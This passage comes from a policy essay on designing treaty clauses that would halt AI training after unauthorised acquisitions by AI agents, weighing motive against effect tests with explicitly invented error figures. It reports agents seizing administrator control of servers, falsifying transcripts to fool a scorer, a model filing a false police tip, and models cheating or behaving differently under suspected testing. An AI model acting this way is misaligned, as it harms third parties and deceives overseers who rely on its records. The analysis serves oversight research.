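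Other methods could authenticate evidence of motive. A verifier can rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. To check a transcript, it would give the same model the recorded input and test whether the model would plausibly have written the recorded reasoning. This would expose a ministry that had written the reasoning itself. It would not expose agents that had falsified the output of their commands, because that output comes from outside the model. The victim's log might expose them. Secure areas on chips could also produce a signed fingerprint of the model, to show that inspectors are testing the same model that ran during the incident. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

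Reruns require a place where neither side fears theft. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) pairs monitoring hardware in each state's data centres with a jointly verified data centre for privacy-preserving checks, which reveal an answer without revealing the data behind it. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order". They also raise the possibility of a jointly built AI evaluator that would examine a model for both sides. It could in principle read every transcript and report only whether it found a goal of the model's own. But it might make the same mistake as GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading in the July investigation and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

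Interviews and whistleblowers would verify whether a person gave the order, which is the element that machines record worst. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. These methods would work less well in a country where an engineer could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

Testing a model's behaviour is the obvious way to check its motives directly, but opinions differ on whether a treaty could use such tests. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes evaluation results for a system's "capabilities and propensities" among the claims a verification system might cover. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current evaluations to show that a model will behave as required, because the evaluations cannot measure propensity and developers may corrupt them. Their objection seems right for a motive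 clause, which depends on the motive for a single acquisition.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes avoiding the dispute by building agents that refuse any instruction that breaches a designated treaty. That might prevent some acquisitions, especially those a state ordered. But a halt trigger is meant for agents that have escaped their developers' control, and the July agents carried out the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

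Few methods for verifying AI agreements are ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of its methods need years of research, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, finds that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, proposes turning broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". "An agent gained administrator control of this server on 11 July" is such a claim, but "The agent wanted to keep running" is one only if both sides first agree on which records would settle it.

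In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". An auditor can check a constraint on a process, such as a cap on a training run, because the developer plans the process and can document it. Nobody plans an agent's power-seeking, so there is nothing to audit until it has happened.

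Auditable constraints could still preserve the evidence needed to apply a trigger. A treaty could require developers to keep every agent's transcripts for a year, to refrain from training on the chain of thought, and to send a neutral body a daily digital fingerprint of their records. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is edited. It would reveal no secrets to the neutral body, but it would expose a state that rewrote a transcript after an accusation. Fingerprints would not help with a transcript that was false or incomplete from the start.

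## Count the errors each test makes

Even with complete and honest records, inspectors would sometimes stop training over a harmless acquisition and sometimes let a dangerous one pass. Nobody has measured how often either clause would cause these errors, but negotiators can do the arithmetic with invented figures, see which ones matter most, and replace them as evidence arrives.

### What each error costs

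A false halt leaves chips and researchers idle in every signatory state and delays any useful work the halted models would have done. It also erodes political support, because a government that has already stopped its laboratories for two false alarms will struggle to defend a third halt. That government can probably leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

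The worst effect of false halts may be that countries leave the agreement, because that also removes protection against later dangers. Suppose that each false halt carries a 2% chance that the United States or China leaves, and that either departure ends the agreement. The 2% is a guess. After ten false halts, the agreement would have about an 82% chance of still being in force (0.98^10), and after 99, about a 14% chance.

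The harm from a missed case is harder to estimate. Often somebody will lock the agent out, as Hugging Face did in July, and little more will happen. In the worst outcome, developers keep training stronger agents by the same methods until people can no longer switch them off. If that outcome were as bad as 10,000 false halts, and one missed case in 100 led to it, the average missed case would be as bad as 100 false halts. Someone persuaded by Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking would put the chance well above one in 100, a critic would put it far lower, and much of their disagreement about the treaty results from this difference.

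Voters will notice a false halt the same day, but a missed case can stay hidden for months. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6. A successful halt is also hard to defend, because nothing terrible happens afterwards and opponents can call it false. Governments will therefore feel more pressure to loosen a trigger than to tighten it, even if missed cases do more damage.

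### 1,000 acquisitions a year

All the figures in this example are invented. The treaty's inspectors review 1,000 unauthorised acquisitions a year, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless.

- The motive test catches 40% of the dangerous acquisitions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 4 correct halts, 6 missed cases and about 10 false halts (9.9).
- The effect test catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. It produces 9 correct halts, 1 missed case and 99 false halts.

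Switching from the motive test to the effect test avoids 5 missed cases and adds 89.1 false halts, or 17.8 false halts for each missed case avoided. The effect test is therefore better only if a missed case is more than about 18 times as bad as a false halt. A government that considers it 100 times as bad should prefer the effect test, and one that considers it 5 times as bad should prefer the motive test.

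The break-even point depends heavily on how rare dangerous acquisitions are. If only 1 of the 1,000 acquisitions were dangerous, the effect test would catch an average of half a case more per year and add about 90 false halts. The effect test would then be justified only if missing a dangerous case were at least about 180 times as bad as a false halt.

The chance of a departure also changes the comparison. If the halts are spread evenly over the year and each false one carries the 2% risk, the effect test catches an average of about 3.9 dangerous acquisitions in the first year before the agreement collapses, and the motive test catches about 3.6. Over two years the totals are about 4.4 and 6.6. The effect test is more sensitive, but it catches fewer over two years because its additional false halts tend to end the agreement sooner.

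However, counting every false halt in full exaggerates the harm from the effect test's errors, because a halt that begins during another one adds little. If each halt lasted a month and halts began at random times, the motive test's 14 halts a year would stop training for about two-thirds of the year, and the effect test's 108 would stop it for practically the whole year. With figures like these, even the motive test comes close to a ban. States that want a conditional halt need a trigger that flags far fewer harmless acquisitions than either test does, or a threshold that keeps most of the 990 from reaching the inspectors.

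### How sure to be before halting

The harm from each kind of error also determines how strong the evidence should be in a single case. Let p be the probability that an acquisition is dangerous, given everything the inspectors know. Let the harm from a false halt be 1 and the harm from a missed case be r.

If the inspectors halt training, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is 1 − p. If they let training continue, they are wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × r. Halting is cheaper when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

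p > 1/(1 + r)

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the inspectors should halt when danger is more likely than not. If a missed case is 18 times as bad as a false halt, they should halt at a probability of about 5%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

The rule also shows how much worse a false halt must be than a missed case to justify a court's standard of proof. Suppose "fully conclusive" evidence, which the International Court of Justice requires for genocide, means a probability of 95%. That standard minimises expected harm only if a false halt is 19 times as bad as a missed case. Few people who want a halt agreement believe this, so a drafter who borrows the Court's wording is probably adopting a view that none of the parties holds.

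### Requiring both tests, or either

A treaty could also halt training only when both tests flag an acquisition, or when either does. To work out the results, assume that the tests make their errors independently, so that the motive test catches 40% of the dangerous acquisitions whether or not the effect test catches them, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones on the same terms. The 1,000 acquisitions then fall into four groups:

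| Flagged by | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger | Halt if a missed case costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 3.6 | 1.0 | 78% | 0.3 false halts |
| Effect test only | 5.4 | 98.0 | 5.2% | 18 false halts |
| Motive test only | 0.4 | 8.9 | 4.3% | 22 false halts |
| Neither test | 0.6 | 882.1 | 0.07% | 1,470 false halts |

Requiring both tests gives 3.6 correct halts, 6.4 missed cases and 1 false halt. Accepting either one gives 9.4 correct halts, 0.6 missed cases and about 108 false halts.

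With these figures, a clause that relies on motive alone is never the best choice. A government that considers a missed case as bad as 10 false halts should require both tests, because a flag from only one doesn't justify a halt. A government that considers it as bad as 50 should accept either, because one flag is then enough. Effect alone is the best choice only when a missed case is as bad as about 18 to 22 false halts. The motive test is still useful alongside the effect test. When the effect test flags an acquisition, the probability of danger is about 8%, and it rises to 78% if the motive test flags it too.

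The assumption that the two tests' errors are independent may well be wrong. Both tests use the same logs, so an agent that falsifies its output can fool both. A capable agent with a dangerous goal might also keep its acquisitions small and its written reasoning innocent. If the errors overlap completely, requiring both tests gives the same results as the motive test alone (4, 6 and 9.9), and accepting either gives the same results as the effect test alone (9, 1 and 99). The tests could also tend to miss different agents, in which case accepting either test would catch more than the table suggests. For example, an agent that hides a single copy of itself on one rented server may stay below an effect threshold but reveal its motive in its reasoning.

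Acquisitions are not independent of one another either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment on networks of 256 AI agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents were cheating on tasks, so the figures may not apply to taking servers, but the attack on Hugging Face also spread through messages among agents. A year's ten dangerous acquisitions could all belong to one outbreak. If the motive test gives the same result for all ten, a 40% catch rate means it catches all ten in four years out of ten and none in the other six.

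The effect test appears to make fewer errors when agents act in groups, provided that each outbreak counts once under the treaty. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting each agent's share as a separate acquisition would give about 700 halts, correct or false, where a sensible government would count one.

### What the records show about rarity

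No public dataset counts dangerous acquisitions, but several records give some idea of how often AI agents overstep. The largest comes from Anthropic, which searched about 481 million transcripts after finding the fourth break-in by a Claude model. These included transcripts from training, from many kinds of evaluation and from the team that probes Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which took place over seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

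That is one serious incident per 120 million transcripts, but using this rate in the example would be a mistake. In most of the transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to acquire anything, while the example starts from acquisitions that have already happened. Anthropic was also looking for internet access, so its search could have missed an agent that took computing power inside the company's own network. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the models did have internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

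When real cases are this rare, even a very good reviewer can raise mostly false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, Anthropic's staff would have had to sort through 9,200 false alarms to find seven real runs. Claude may also have missed incidents of the kind that misled another monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing around it was real.

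The rate is very different when a model has the opportunity to overstep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Both rates are correct, but neither predicts how often the same model would overstep while working for a paying customer.

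Minor incidents are presumably much more common than serious ones, and most of a treaty's false halts would come from them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups examples into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on the web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

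In the best-known case, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police and the company confirmed in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was alarming, but Claude gained nothing by it, so neither clause would apply. Getting the fee-restricted data and running commands on the server were acquisitions. An effect clause that counted any unauthorised access would have halted training over them, but one that required administrator control might not have, depending on what the commands allowed. Whether the motive clause applied would depend on why Claude took these actions, but Anthropic published less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems.

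Governments do respond to incidents this small. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. That response was much less disruptive than a halt, which suggests that a treaty should allow such responses.

The December results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, cover a wider range of developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, and for Claude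 Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These figures are rates of cheating, which includes tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, rather than rates of power-seeking. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Models released within months of one another can differ almost eightyfold in how often they break rules. If dangerous acquisitions vary half as much, a threshold that suits one developer's agents will be badly wrong for another's. In the example, the break-even point moved from 18 false halts to 180 when danger became ten times rarer.

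How hard investigators look also changes the rate they find. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. An American government audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, so it is not directly comparable with the other two rates. Those two differ more than tenfold, and a treaty that relied on the lower one could badly underestimate how often models cheat.

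Negotiators could measure the error rates of their own tests with a technique from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026). Human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes when they look for cheating, so Efroni builds detectable loopholes into the tasks, which lets software reliably record whether an agent used one. Inspectors could plant exposed passwords in the same way and see how many thefts each test caught. This would measure the effect test's misses well, but it would be less useful for the motive test, because knowing that an agent took a password does not show why it did.

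### Why the rates move once a test is in force

Error rates measured before a treaty starts will not hold afterwards, because states, developers and agents all adapt to it. States can evade the motive test by withholding or shaping evidence, and the effect test by claiming to have ordered an acquisition. The motive test is easier to evade. Agents may react even to a check they only expect. The ones that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, although it made no such check.

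Kouremetis found that telling the models to solve the challenge legitimately, listing what was forbidden and threatening automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions. An inspector who checked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

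Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that publishes news, reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested, though Anthropic called the effect moderate. But when Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did harm in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, they always said beforehand that their surroundings were simulated, which may have been an excuse. Error rates from planted passwords could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the model.

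Detection may get harder even if nobody tries to evade it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. The institute's own monitor also misses some cheating. UK AISI revised it several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much it missed using examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's results as lower bounds. Treaty inspectors under pressure to avoid false halts would probably also tune their tests to reduce false positives.

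Suppose adaptation cuts the motive test's catch rate for dangerous acquisitions from 40% to 10%, and nothing else changes. The motive test now gives 1 correct halt, 9 missed cases and the same 9.9 false halts. The effect test catches 8 more dangerous acquisitions but makes 89.1 more false halts, so it is better if a missed case is more than about 11 times as bad as a false halt, down from 18 times. Halting only when both tests are positive would catch just 0.9 of the 10 dangerous acquisitions.

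The effect test's detection rate could fall too, since an agent or a government that knows the threshold can stay just below it. If the effect test caught only 50% while the motive test caught 10%, its advantage would shrink to 4 cases and the break-even point would rise to about 22. The comparison therefore depends on which detection rate falls faster. The motive test's probably would, because the suspected state holds nearly all the evidence of motive.

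Some adaptation by companies would reduce false halts. If a halt depended on whether somebody had recorded permission, companies would start recording it, and the delivery company's overnight rental would never reach an inspector. If this removed 80% of the harmless acquisitions, 198 would remain. The effect test would wrongly flag about 20 of them and the motive test about 2. If the catch rates stayed the same, the effect test would be better when missing a case was more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false halt.

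Developers' defences also reduce the number of acquisitions that can trigger an effect clause. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action and ends the task. As these defences improve, there will be fewer halts, but each remaining acquisition will be more worrying because the agent got past a system designed to stop it. Inspectors should therefore start from a higher probability of danger than the 1% in the example.

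## Combine the two tests in one clause

In the example with invented figures for 1,000 acquisitions a year, the motive test was most useful as a second check on acquisitions that the effect test had already flagged. A drafter who wants both tests in one clause must also decide which comes first, who must prove each, and what happens when evidence is missing. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that mix effects with purposes. None of these laws halts training, but a regulator would have to prove something different under each.

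### Reporting laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An incident can qualify in four ways, three of which require harm. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

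The remaining way requires no harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided that this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An investigator has to prove that the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, but not what it wanted to do once it had got around them. The model is covered whether it was trying to finish an assigned task or pursuing a goal of its own. The deception wording is much easier to prove than the motive clause, because the false statement and the control it defeated both leave records.

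The wording would probably treat this summer's two main incidents differently. Neither is known to have hurt anyone, so only deception could count. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to evade oversight, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face made their transcripts show commands they had not run, to fool a scorer. California's definition covers those agents' deception if the scorer counts as monitoring and the danger was great enough. The exception for tests excuses only the behaviour that a test was meant to produce. It would not obviously help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not faked records. A halt agreement could copy this exception.

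California's legislators moved towards an effect-based test as they amended the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Waiting for harm is tolerable in a law that only triggers a report, but in a halt agreement it would let states keep training until harm occurred.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend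 the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that one has.

The reasonable-belief rule is the most useful part of either law for a treaty. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had made themselves administrators of the company's internal software store, but its leaders had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing. If a reporting duty begins when a company "discovers" an incident, the company can argue about what it had understood, whereas New York's wording depends on the facts the company had. A treaty with the same rule, applied to administrator-level break-ins, would have required a report by 8 July, three days before any Hugging Face server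 ran the agents' code.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later ones. It does not fine the developer for the incident itself, so an honest company loses little by reporting. Under a halt agreement, an honest company could lose much more, because its report may stop its training. Whatever clause the drafters choose, they will need much heavier penalties for failing to report.

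### "Objective or effect" in European law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* conclude from the word "effect" that "intent is not a necessary requirement". The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people from its training data, even if nobody wanted it to.

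But the choice between objective and effect is only part of one of four conditions. A regulator must also show that a company sold, supplied or used the system, that the system used one of the banned techniques, and that the distorted behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Suppose a shop builds a chatbot that lies to customers to get them to buy a more expensive umbrella. The shop's objective is clear, but the regulator would still lose because buying a more expensive umbrella does not cause significant harm.

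A halt agreement could use the same arrangement, in which either motive or effect is enough if the danger reaches a minimum level. An agent that rented a $5 server for its own project would not trigger a training halt across the signatory states. Neither would an agent that used the server to hide a copy of itself, unless the drafters treated self-copying as dangerous at any scale.

EU competition law has more experience with these alternatives. It bans agreements between companies whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. If two cement makers agree on a price, the regulator has to prove the agreement but not what it cost their customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-133/24* (2026) restates that a court examines the object first and turns to the effects only if it finds no anticompetitive object.

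The regulator must show from an agreement's content, context and aims that this type of agreement is harmful enough by its nature that nobody needs to measure the damage. The companies' intentions are not decisive, so "object" here does not mean motive. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a list of acts that are so rarely innocent that they can be treated the same way. The redrafted effect clause already contains two: gaining administrator control of someone else's system, and running a copy of a model where no person had placed one.

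Ruling on object alone to avoid examining effects can end up taking longer. In 2007 the European Commission ruled against fees that a French bank-card group had imposed on its members, and a lower court upheld the ruling based on the group's object alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment in *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014). The lower court had explained how the fees could restrict competition but not why they were harmful enough by nature to be condemned without examining their effects, and it had assessed their potential effects while claiming to examine their object. The Court sent the case back for a proper examination of the effects, seven years after the Commission's ruling.

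The 2026 case may make this worse. In April 2020, Portuguese football clubs agreed not to hire one another's players who had broken their contracts because of the pandemic. Agreements not to poach workers usually look bad on their face, but the judges told the Portuguese court to weigh the circumstances of the pandemic before deciding. Competition Bulletin's commentary on the case, *Tondela* (2026), points out that a court that studies a market in this depth has done much of the groundwork for an effects case. A tribunal deciding whether an acquisition was power-seeking "by its nature" could end up having to do the same.

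European courts start with an agreement's object because it is usually easier to prove than its effect. A court can read a price-fixing agreement but has to estimate its effect on prices. With AI agents, effects are easier to prove than motive, because victims and cloud providers hold evidence of an agent's effects, while the developer holds the evidence of its motive. A halt clause should therefore start with the effects.

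### Requiring both, or accepting either

If a halt requires both tests, the accusing state has to prove motive as well as effect, and the accused state can prevent the halt by withholding the transcripts that would show motive. In the Hugging Face case, such a clause could not have applied before 26 August, when the findings on motive came out, and there were findings only because OpenAI had let investigators in. The structure suits governments whose main fear is a false halt. Its weakness is that a developer or an agent has to defeat only one of the tests and will choose the easier one.

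If either test is enough to trigger the clause, the accuser can use whichever it can prove. That will nearly always be the effect test, so in practice this is an effect clause with a motive test added. The motive test matters for acquisitions below the effect threshold. In those cases the accuser usually has no victim or outside records to point to, but it could still allege a bad motive and demand the rival's transcripts.

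Accepting either test would also punish companies for studying their own models. Suppose a developer finds, in a routine review, that one of its agents rented a single server to pursue a goal nobody gave it. Publishing that finding would halt training in every signatory state, so few developers would look hard for such behavior. This seems a worse flaw than the additional false halts, because much of the public evidence about agents' motives comes from companies' own disclosures.

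### Presuming the worst

A third arrangement requires the accusing state to prove only the effect, which creates a presumption that the agent was seeking power. The accused state can rebut the presumption by proving that the agent was serving a goal that a person had assigned. This puts the burden of proof about motive on the state that has the transcripts, so that state no longer benefits from withholding them.

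How well the clause works depends almost entirely on how much proof a rebuttal needs. A lenient standard would accept a sincere explanation that later turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's July account of its models' beliefs was sincere, but the company withdrew much of it six weeks later, though not its finding that the models had no goals beyond their tasks. A strict standard may be impossible to meet, because no one can yet reliably prove that a model lacks a hidden goal. If nobody can rebut the presumption, the hearing will never change the outcome, and effects alone will trigger the clause.

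Another problem is that every state has to stop if no rebuttal comes, even though only one state can explain the agent. If a country two years behind in AI lost control of an agent, it could freeze the leading laboratories abroad by refusing to explain the agent, and would lose much less from freezing its own. The treaty should therefore penalize only the state that fails to cooperate.

### A pause that the evidence can lengthen

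Under a staged clause, an effect starts a short pause for everyone while inspectors investigate motive. Evidence of a bad motive lengthens the pause. If a state refuses access, the pause lengthens for that state only. The accusing state must show the effect, the state that holds the records must open them, and the inspectors must establish the motive.

The pause has to be long enough for the inspectors to reach findings. The findings on the Hugging Face attack came 37 days after OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's second account of its incidents came 41 days after the first, and its agreement with METR, the outside investigator, runs for an initial eight weeks. A 30-day pause would have ended before any of these periods did, while a 60-day pause would have covered all three, though METR's by only four days.

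Sixty days is still a long time to stop an industry. Six pauses of that length, one after another, would fill a year. The clause is tolerable only if agents rarely cross the threshold or if most innocent cases end early, so it should give a cooperative state a way to end the pause before the 60 days are up:

> 1. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that AI agents have made an acquisition covered by the effect clause, each Party shall suspend covered training for 60 days. The Party whose developer ran the agents shall stop them, cancel every credential they obtained, and give inspectors access to the transcripts, models and staff they ask for.
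> 2. The suspension ends early if the inspectors find that the agents probably acted only for final goals that a person had given them in a recorded instruction naming the task.
> 3. The suspension continues for up to a year if the inspectors find that the agents probably acted, wholly or partly, for any other final goal.
> 4. A Party that withholds access, or that destroyed records it had a duty to keep, shall keep its covered training suspended until it complies.
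> 5. Each Party shall report smaller unauthorised acquisitions. Inspectors may investigate these without a suspension, and a finding under paragraph 3 starts one.

"Reasonable grounds" follows New York's rule, so the pause can begin before a forensic count is complete. The duty to cancel credentials comes from the Hugging Face case, and it is needed because shutting down agents does not undo their acquisitions. Axios reported that, in a separate test, another OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself.

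The inspectors should also examine the developer's training records. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. If one company's training exercises caused the behaviour, that company can remove them, and the signatories would have good reason to end a long suspension early. If other laboratories train their agents similarly, the case for a general halt is stronger.

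The most serious weakness of the staged clause is deadlock. If the United States and China each appoint half the inspectors, the panel may split, and then neither paragraph 2 nor paragraph 3 applies. As drafted, the suspension lapses after 60 days and training resumes. A government that worries more about missed cases would want the opposite default, with training suspended until a majority finds that the agents were serving an assigned goal. With an evenly divided panel, the default will often decide the case, so the two governments should expect to argue over it more than over the definitions.

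Paragraph 4 assumes that a state would rather reveal its secrets than stop training. A state whose armed forces use the model may prefer to keep its training suspended, or to announce that it has stopped and continue anyway. Other states could check for continued training by monitoring chips, which is much easier than establishing a motive. They could do little about a state that accepts suspension, except hope that falling behind changes its mind before it leaves the treaty.

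Under this clause, a trailing state could also gain from staging an incident, because much of the 60 days might pass before the inspectors exposed it. The treaty could add any days lost this way to the guilty state's own suspension.

### Four cases under three clauses

The redrafted motive clause, the redrafted effect clause and the staged clause can be compared on the two incidents and two invented cases. In the first invented case, a film studio tells an agent to rent $5 million of computing time to render a film, and a manager signs the order beforehand.

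In the second, the same model works as an agent for 400 companies, and at each one it diverts $300 of cloud computing a week to a project that no person gave it. One agent would need more than six years to reach the effect clause's $100,000 limit. Together the 400 agents take $120,000 every week, but the effect clause adds up only what agents acquire by sharing access or information, and these agents never communicate.

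| Case | Motive clause | Effect clause | Staged clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 incident | No halt, unless the model was after the score | Halt only if the leaked credentials gave administrator control | If they did, a pause that probably ends early. If not, an inspection |
| Hugging Face attack | Probably a halt, from 26 August | Halt from 5 July if OpenAI had reported it, otherwise from 20 July | A pause from the same date, probably lengthened |
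| Authorised bulk purchase | No halt | No halt if the permission is on record | No pause if the permission is on record |
| Slow accumulation | Halt, if anyone finds out the reason | No halt | Inspection if the companies notice, then a halt |

Under the effect clause, the outcome depends on whether the leaked credentials allowed Mythos 5 to gain administrator control, a detail that has little to do with how worrying the model was. The staged clause is less sensitive to this detail because inspectors examine the incident either way. They would then have to decide whether the model's goal was the flag or the score, which Anthropic's experiments did not settle.

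In the Hugging Face case, a pause that began on 5 July would have run until 3 September, so the findings of 26 August would have come eight days before it ended. The inspectors would then have had to choose between two accounts. OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but it also described them as a byproduct of the test, which would be a reason to end the pause early. The outside investigators' finding about the scorer, which seems the more convincing account, would be a reason to extend it. The pause would already have been in force while the inspectors decided, whereas the motive clause would have delayed it until they had an answer.

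The studio's purchase passes all three clauses, which illustrates that size alone should not matter. If the manager had approved the order by telephone and nobody wrote it down, the motive clause would still not be triggered, because the studio did give permission. The effect clause, however, would halt frontier training because the approval was not recorded. The staged clause would also halt it until the inspectors had interviewed the manager, and even then paragraph 2 requires a *recorded* instruction. The drafters should let the inspectors accept other proof of permission when the agent's goal is obvious and the purchase harmed no one. Extending this exception to anything worse would encourage developers to approve break-ins after the event.

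Slow accumulation is the hardest case. The motive clause covers it in principle, but nobody has a reason to read the transcripts of an agent that has set off no alarm. The effect clause doesn't cover it. Under the staged clause, inspectors might receive dozens of reports of small, unexplained cloud charges, see that the same model was involved each time, and ask its developer for the transcripts. This depends on somebody noticing the charges. For a company that spends $50,000 a month on cloud computing, $300 a week is less than 3% of the bill, and an agent that took $30 a week would probably go undetected under all three clauses.
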